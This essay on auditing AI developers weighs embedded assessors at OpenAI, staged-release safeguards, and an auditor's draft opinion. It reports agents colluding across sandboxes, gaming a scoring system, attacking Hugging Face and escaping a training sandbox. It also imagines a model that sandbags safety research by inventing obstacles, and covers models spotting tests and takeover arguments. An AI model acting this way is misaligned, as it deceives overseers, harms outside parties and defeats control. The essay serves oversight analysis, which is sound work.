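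METR seems to have the most freedom to find something unlisted. OpenAI has asked it to look for failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed, and lets it set its own priorities within the chosen training run, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo has six people and four months, but it starts from four claims about one known hazard, which is models subverting their controls. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that none occurred during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

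Critics argue that OpenAI has not given assessors the access Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

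These restrictions matter more for unlisted hazards than for listed ones. An assessor with a specific question can request the relevant documents, but employees may first mention something odd in a casual message to a colleague. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots."

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn least about some of the newest systems, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw.

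### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on ways to trick the automated scoring system. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

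This category of hazard was on the lists. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, California's law covers a model evading control, and the EU Code covers both. An appendix to the Code also lists collusion with other AI systems as a tendency developers should consider. But there is no sign that anyone had listed the specific mechanism, in which agents given impossible tasks found one another through shared equipment and organised a search for ways to cheat.

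Tests of single agents could easily have missed it. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Anderson concludes more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups.

The warnings began in May, when agents in separate test environments started leaving each other messages, according to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that publishes a newsletter on AI risk. Apparently, researchers had failed to give a model a file it needed, and it asked other models for help. OpenAI did not notice the messages until 4 July, when changes the agents had made caused a service outage. OpenAI then revoked the administrative privileges the agents had gained, patched the system, removed their means of communication and continued training,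 but agents set up a new message board on 8 July.

A process audit could have helped at two points. Before July, an auditor could have found the gap by trying to send a message from one environment to another, though one who only read that the environments were separate might have been satisfied. Security engineers knew how to test safeguards this way long before AI agents existed. After the outage, an auditor could have asked whether staff had searched the logs for similar behaviour, whether anyone had checked for other channels, and who had decided that training could continue. By then the hazard was at least partly known, so the later attack happened more because the hazard was underappreciated than because it was unknown.

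But the auditor would have had only four days to ask those questions before the new message board appeared, so an annual audit would almost certainly have come too late. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents, which would at least have given someone the chance to ask. Better isolation might not be enough in the long run. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

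The incident also prompted other companies to look for the same problem. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic searched its records and found that several of its models had broken into companies from supposedly sealed environments, and Meta then made a similar discovery. OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had also found cases of its models exceeding the limits of a test. Separately, Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that researchers found about 18,000 posts on a public German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. An auditor could have requested searches like these earlier without knowing what they would find, because checking whether test systems stayed within their limits is a routine control.

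### An imagined model that holds back on safety research

Suppose Larkfield's newest model sometimes does worse work on safety research without telling anyone. Staff see it abandon solutions that work and invent obstacles. They then give it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completes 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version.

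Some lists already include the general category, sandbagging. OpenAI's framework has it as a research category, and Apollo Research notes that the EU Code requires developers to guard against models that strategically underperform in evaluations. But people who worry about sandbagging mostly mean a model that hides a dangerous ability during a test, while Larkfield's model does poor work on tasks that researchers want done. A team that looked only for hidden dangerous abilities could miss this.

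In this example, employees notice the problem while using the model. If Larkfield's automated monitors miss it, an auditor who confirms that the monitors are running and that someone reviews their alerts will probably find nothing wrong.

A tester would not learn much from a single result either. With these invented figures, the model fails 90% of the items in the safety version and 84% in the other, so a failure is only about 1.07 times as likely in the safety version. By a standard calculation, a tester would need roughly 500 independent items in each version for an 80% chance of detecting this gap. Only product evidence can establish the problem, but Larkfield would probably not collect it unless staff reported something odd and someone took them seriously.

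METR's assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run could help with such problems, because METR can examine versions of a model from different stages of training and see when a recurring behavior first appears.

The example is also relevant to auditors who use AI. The investigators of the July attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. If an agent quietly searched poorly for evidence against its developer, the report might still look thorough.

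### What the assessors say they did not cover

Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it, are fairly open about the limits of their investigation. They state that it did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation process or its planned fixes. They also did not confirm the claims in OpenAI's own report and, according to Charnock and colleagues, could not query the model involved. The report by Wijk and colleagues is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it does not show how well OpenAI responded to the warning on 4 July, which a process auditor would most want to know.

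Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". It will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's similar right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

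None of these organisations offers an opinion that a developer has found every serious hazard. Charnock and colleagues hope that broader embedded assessments will reveal more "unknown unknowns", but their recommendations focus on three known concerns: how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether models have the goals their developers intended.

### Checking whether anyone acts on surprises

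The strongest argument for auditing governance is that an auditor can check how a company handles a surprise without having predicted the surprise. In July, OpenAI noticed the outage before anyone there understood the hazard, and responded with a repair that failed to prevent a much larger incident. In the imagined case of the underperforming model, staff suspicions led to a controlled comparison.

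An auditor who traced ten anomalies through Larkfield's records could also interview the people who first saw them and compare their accounts with the records. Where the law requires incident reports, as in California, the auditor could check whether any of the ten should have been reported to the state. If several had gone no further than a conversation between two engineers, the company would probably mishandle an unlisted hazard too.

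A good result would be weaker evidence, because the next surprise could be the first of its kind and cause serious harm before anyone could respond. The auditor would also need to speak to staff whom managers had not chosen. OpenAI's approved list makes this difficult, as would employees' fear of losing their jobs.

Someone must also have the power to act on what the auditor finds. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be responsible for the company's response, that serious concerns go to the board, and that the company publish which recommendations it will adopt. They also propose that the worst unresolved problems eventually go to a government body. Transluce can take disagreements over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee that receives its findings, but its published terms do not give it the power to pause a training run.

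## Which safeguards from the older fields can an AI developer use before release?

Nuclear engineers, NASA and drug developers used safeguards that limited harm even though nobody knew in advance what would go wrong. An AI developer can copy most of these before releasing a model, but none works quite as well on AI. The table pairs each safeguard with its nearest equivalent at Larkfield.

| Older safeguard | Nearest AI equivalent | Main weakness of the match |
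|---|---|---|
| Distance and containment around a reactor | Isolated computers | The model may find a way out, and an escaped copy is as capable as the original |
| A prototype at low power | A weaker model, or one with fewer tools | No single measure of capability tracks the possible harm |
| A flight without a crew | A trial in which the model has no real powers | The model may be able to tell |
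| One volunteer first | A few employees first | Each employee gets the full-strength model |
| Destroying a reactor on purpose | Training a model to have a known flaw | Planted flaws may not resemble accidental ones |

### Isolation instead of distance

The reactor committee's distance rule protected people whatever caused the accident, and isolating an AI model has the same advantage. If Larkfield's model runs on machines with no outside connection, it can't attack another company's servers. This holds whether the attack would have resulted from a training error, a careless instruction or something nobody has thought of.

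But AI agents, unlike radioactive gas in a containment building, can search for gaps. They have repeatedly got past the limits of their test environments, including before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed off.

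Distance also gave people some protection when containment failed, because a radioactive cloud thins out as it spreads. But an AI model can be copied to a distant computer without degrading, and the copies can run in many places at once.

A more capable model is both more dangerous outside its isolated computers and more likely to get out of them, so isolation, like containment in the largest reactors, is not a fully independent barrier. Larkfield could strengthen isolation by removing network hardware, but people would still have to read the model's answers for it to be useful, and those answers could persuade someone to do something harmful.

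The danger also starts earlier with AI. Fermi 1 could not melt down before it was fueled, but an AI agent can act while its developers are still training it. Larkfield therefore needs to isolate its agent long before it considers a release.

### A weaker model first

Larkfield could start with a smaller model, or give the full one fewer tools, shorter tasks and no permission to change files. Such limits help against hazards nobody has listed, because an agent without access to email can't do harm by email, whatever the cause.

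Reactor engineers could measure power in kilowatts, and the amount of radioactive material that might escape rose with it. AI developers have no such scale, since a model that gets slightly better at predicting text may get much better at hacking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that AI will gain abilities that people had not considered, and that anyone with a fixed list of what it will do is starting from a bad premise. If Larkfield defines its limit by a list of dangerous abilities, the limit can miss unforeseen ones, just as a hazard list can miss unforeseen hazards. A limit on tools and permissions is less vulnerable to this problem, because Larkfield knows which tools it supplied even if it doesn't know everything the model could do with them.

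Good early results are weaker evidence about a finished AI model than a trouble-free start-up at low power is about a reactor. A reactor running at a tenth of its power is the same machine that will later run at full power, but a smaller AI model is a different system from the larger one that follows it. Even a single model can change as its developers train it further.

### Trials without real powers

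Larkfield could test its agent in a copy of the company with invented customers, play money and email that reaches no one. Like the uncrewed Artemis I flight, this test could reveal a fault that nobody was looking for, without hurting anyone.

A model might behave differently in a test if it can tell that the customers are invented, whereas a heat shield chars the same way with or without astronauts behind it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to judge which were which. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Today's models are far more capable and are probably better at this.

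An agent that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, but Larkfield can't assume that it will. It could make its trials more realistic by replaying records of real work, then check whether the agent behaves the same way after release. Some opportunities are very hard to fake, however. Larkfield can set up a convincing bank account, but it probably can't convince an agent that it controls a country's electricity grid.

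### A few users first

AI companies already release some models in stages. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July. Larkfield could begin even more cautiously, with five employees for a month, then fifty, then a few customers. This would not help if the harm took longer than a month to appear, as it did with fialuridine.

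Limiting the number of users is also a poor substitute for lowering the dose. The first volunteers could have received a hundredth as much TGN1412, which would probably have made any reaction much milder. Larkfield's five employees would get the whole model, and if the worst thing it might do is steal the company's secrets, it could do that with only one user. Employees may also have access to code, model files and security systems that customers never see. Unimportant work on isolated machines would be a safer first stage than ordinary use inside the company, though less convenient.

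Doctors can withhold a drug from the remaining volunteers once the first becomes ill. Larkfield can switch off every copy of the model that it runs, but it can't take back published secrets or a stolen copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Unlike drug volunteers, the people a model harms may never have agreed to take part.

### Breaking models on purpose

The BORAX team destroyed a reactor to learn what a power surge would do. Similarly, AI researchers can train a model to have a particular flaw and check whether their tests detect it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide this. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data succeeded, but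 the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed.

The experiment suggests that an auditor needs deep access, though four teams and one flaw are a small sample. A team's failure to find the flaw is more informative than a success, as it would be if an auditor planted flaws to check a search team.

### Where AI is easier to study

AI developers can easily repeat a test from exactly the same starting point, which gives them a great advantage over the older fields. NASA had only one heat shield to examine after Artemis I, and doctors cannot return a trial volunteer to their condition before a dose. Suppose Larkfield's agent opens a forbidden file once in 10,000 runs. Engineers can restore its state from just before the task, run it another 100,000 times, and expect about ten more cases. They can then change one condition at a time until they find the cause. They can also go back to saved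 versions of the model.

Investigators can look inside a model as well. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can use interpretability methods to measure activity in the network itself. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for making AI do what people intend, and that detecting bad behaviour matters more than preventing it. Barak deliberately leaves out caveats, and detection comes too late for harm that can't be reversed. But he seems right that interpretability is not sufficient, because researchers can misread internal activity, and written reasoning may omit what drove an action.

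Being able to repeat trials easily is most useful once a problem has appeared, because repetition won't reveal a harm if the trials leave out the conditions in which it occurs.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a hard case because it set out to skip most of these stages. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 (Fortune, 2024). On its website, SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Superintelligence generally means an AI far more capable than any person. SSI plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, without product cycles or short-term commercial pressure.

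This has some merit. In Benjamin and colleagues' guidelines, programmes under time pressure generally had higher multipliers for missed risk, and SSI should be under less time pressure because it has no products to launch. But the guidelines also link novelty to missed risk, and SSI's project is very novel. Without users, SSI would also have to find every problem itself.

Sutskever has since become less committed to the direct route. In a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, and Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time and because it is valuable for the best AI to be out in the world. He now put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. Even on the direct route, he said, SSI would release its AI gradually, and the only question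 was what to release first.

Sutskever supports release mainly because he thinks people, including most AI researchers, cannot really imagine very powerful AI until they see it. Patel, rather than Sutskever, made the engineering argument that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. The two reasons could lead to quite different plans, because a few public demonstrations might be enough to show people what AI can do, but finding rare faults takes long and varied use.

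Sutskever also compared the first release to a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn, and who becomes a programmer or a doctor through trial and error. An auditor who tested such a system before release would have examined it before it learned to do its job.

By late 2026 SSI had much more money and computing power, but still no public track record. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that Nvidia invested in July after getting "rare access" to SSI's research, and that the deal would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. SSI had then released no notable models or research papers. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, expected its first language model within days. The article also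 relayed unconfirmed claims that the model can update its own weights while reading a document. SSI appears to have made no public release by early December.

Outsiders can check very little about SSI. Even its staff size is uncertain. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, counted 33 people on LinkedIn in July, while Globes put the number above 50 a month later. Nvidia has seen some of the research and praised SSI's progress, but it is an investor and will supply SSI's chips, so it had more reason to look for promise than for danger. California's SB 53 requires a published safety framework only from developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and SSI has no revenue, according to 智东西.

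An auditor invited into SSI could learn much more, such as who can stop a training run and how well SSI isolates its models. The auditor should also ask whether staff already use the models to write code or run experiments. If they do, the models have real powers inside the company, even though it has no customers.

### Does evidence from weaker systems carry over?

On the direct route, SSI would have to judge a superintelligence largely from its own tests of weaker systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think nobody can safely do that. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers have to align an AI (give it the aims they intend) before it is powerful enough to kill them, and that the alignment must then hold once it has that power. On this argument,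 developers cannot test the alignment in the conditions that matter, because nobody would survive a failed test to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

A weaker AI has no realistic chance of taking over, so its good behaviour may only reflect a lack of opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing a colleague as the pretend dictator of a town before making him the real dictator of a country. He may behave well in the town because the residents are watching and can still throw him out. Developers could try to read the AI's internal states or trick it into believing that it has a real opportunity, but they would then be relying on a theory of how the AI thinks. Nobody has tested that theory in the real situation either, and the AI's thinking may change as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and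 Soares accept that engineers who understand their system very well sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as with some space probes, but they do not believe that AI researchers understand theirs nearly well enough.

Barak, in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, expects a long series of models, each a little more capable and trusted with a little more than the last. An AI would start as an intern, become a manager, and perhaps serve as a real mayor before anyone put it in charge of a country. Barak thinks it highly unlikely that the models could take everyone by surprise, because they would have to hide their aims perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes in the rest of their work. He expects failures to grow larger over time, so that developers can see which methods still work as models improve. He also objects that the book describes reactor and spacecraft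 accidents but not the many reactors that worked and spacecraft that returned.

Critics replied in the comments that gradual progress doesn't remove the last step, because developers might fix every failure they see and still miss a model that avoids thinking about taking over because it can't yet win. Another commenter argued that new conditions don't always differ in ways that matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

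Repeated chances to catch a hidden aim help more if they are independent. Suppose each of five generations of models has a 50% chance of exposing the aim. If those chances are independent, it stays hidden through all five only about 3% of the time. If whatever conceals it in the first generation also conceals it in the others, it stays hidden 50% of the time. Barak expects something closer to the first case, while Yudkowsky and Soares fear something closer to the second.

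Rapid progress would also leave developers little time to learn from failures. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner worries that developers could go from recognisably human-level systems to vastly superhuman ones in less than a year. A critic commenting on *The Problem*, another statement of the institute's case, thought that three years of work with near-human AI would make it much harder to judge whether a takeover was likely. A Lawfare review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including what happens before the first superhuman system.

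The older fields offer examples for both sides. Rocket engineers found and fixed many faults during early flights, and later flights were safer. But at SPERT, the results followed the expected trend until the test that destroyed the core. Neither example settles the matter for AI, because rockets and reactors cannot conceal faults on purpose.

The incidents of 2026 partly support Barak, since AI agents misbehaved in ways people could discover, long before any of them could overpower its makers. But a clear warning in early July did not prevent the larger attack later that month. Barak concedes that people may explain such failures away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all". NASA explained away foam strikes in much the same way. The agents that investigators caught also provide little evidence about agents that hide better.

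Barak's argument assumes that developers deploy each generation of models. A company that released nothing until the end would miss most of the failures he expects people to learn from. The direct route is difficult to defend on either view, because SSI's evidence from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and SSI would have collected too little of it if Barak is right.

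### A safeguard before each step up in capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a form of staged exposure that increases capability, rather than dose, in steps. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

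Constantin reports that OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure of progress. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first word, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for N words. (In practice, models predict words or parts of words.) If a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. Choosing among four equally likely words each time would give the same score, and a lower score is better.

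Perplexity, like a reactor's thermal power, is a single number that regulators could use without listing hazards. The AEC could use a reactor's power to estimate how much radioactive material it held, but nobody has a formula for the harm that a model with a given perplexity could do. Reinforcement learning or better tools could make a model much more dangerous without improving its perplexity. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text for the scores to be comparable.

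Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is sensible, and an auditor could test the ability to monitor a model by making it misbehave on purpose and seeing whether the monitors notice. Monitoring also matters to the dispute over weaker systems, because developers can learn from failures only while they can still see them.

However, Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI had paused its own work in September, by its account at "a real competitive cost". But until someone sets a threshold, an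 auditor has nothing to check. Sutskever, who faces the same difficulty, told Patel that capping the power of the most powerful AI would help, but that he was not sure how to do it.

### The strongest statement an auditor could sign

Suppose a laboratory like SSI, with no products or customers, wants an audit opinion on its first model before a small release. No auditor could honestly certify that the model is safe. The draft below, which uses invented figures, is about the most an auditor could sign, and only with evidence for each clause.

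| Clause | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| This opinion covers only the model version, tools and permissions listed in the annex. | Digital fingerprints showing that the tested files and the released files are identical, and a full list of tools and permissions |
| From January to June, the laboratory followed its safety framework in all material respects. | Sampled controls, system logs, and interviews with staff whom the auditor chose |
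| The test results in the annex are genuine and complete. | Raw logs of every run, including abandoned ones, and a random sample of tests that the auditor repeated |
| The laboratory searched for unlisted hazards as described in the annex, and properly followed up every anomaly we sampled. | Separate hazard lists from independent teams, records of the ideas they dismissed, and anomalies traced from first report to repair |
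| We saw no listed harm in 300,000 trials. If real use resembles the trials, the rate of such harm is below 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. | Independent trials, chosen at random from the expected uses, and a check that the scoring catches the listed harms |
| We found no sign that the model behaves differently when tested. Our methods exposed all 20 models that researchers had trained to do so. | Access to weights and training data, and a blind trial that mixed the 20 flawed models with sound ones |
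| In 30 days of attempts, neither our testers nor the model breached its isolation. In a drill, staff stopped every running copy within ten minutes. | Attack tests by people with inside knowledge, and an unannounced shutdown |
| The first release is limited to 100 users for 60 days, and a named person outside the project can end it. | Technical limits on access, written authority, and a drill in which that person stops the release |
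| We give no opinion on hazards that nobody has identified, on powers the model did not have in our trials, or on later models. | None, because this clause marks where the evidence ends |

Auditors can check the clauses on compliance and on genuine test results using ordinary audit methods, so the model's novelty is not much of an obstacle. But the laboratory would first have to write a framework specific enough to check.

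The clause on the rate of harm would be much harder to support. Larkfield could choose its trials from records of what customers ask for, but a laboratory without customers would have to guess. The auditor might do better to report the 300,000 results and leave out the rate.

Catching all 20 flawed models would also let the auditor claim, with 95% confidence, only that the method detects at least 86% of models with flaws like those the researchers planted. A method that detects 86% of such models has about a 5% chance of catching all 20, since 0.86 to the twentieth power is about 0.05.

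If the model updates its weights as it works, as the unconfirmed reports about SSI suggest, the clause on the model version would make the opinion lapse on the first day of use. The laboratory could avoid this by releasing a frozen copy, letting a second copy learn in isolation, and repeating the tests each time before replacing the released copy. The speed of the auditor's testing would then limit how often users get an updated model.
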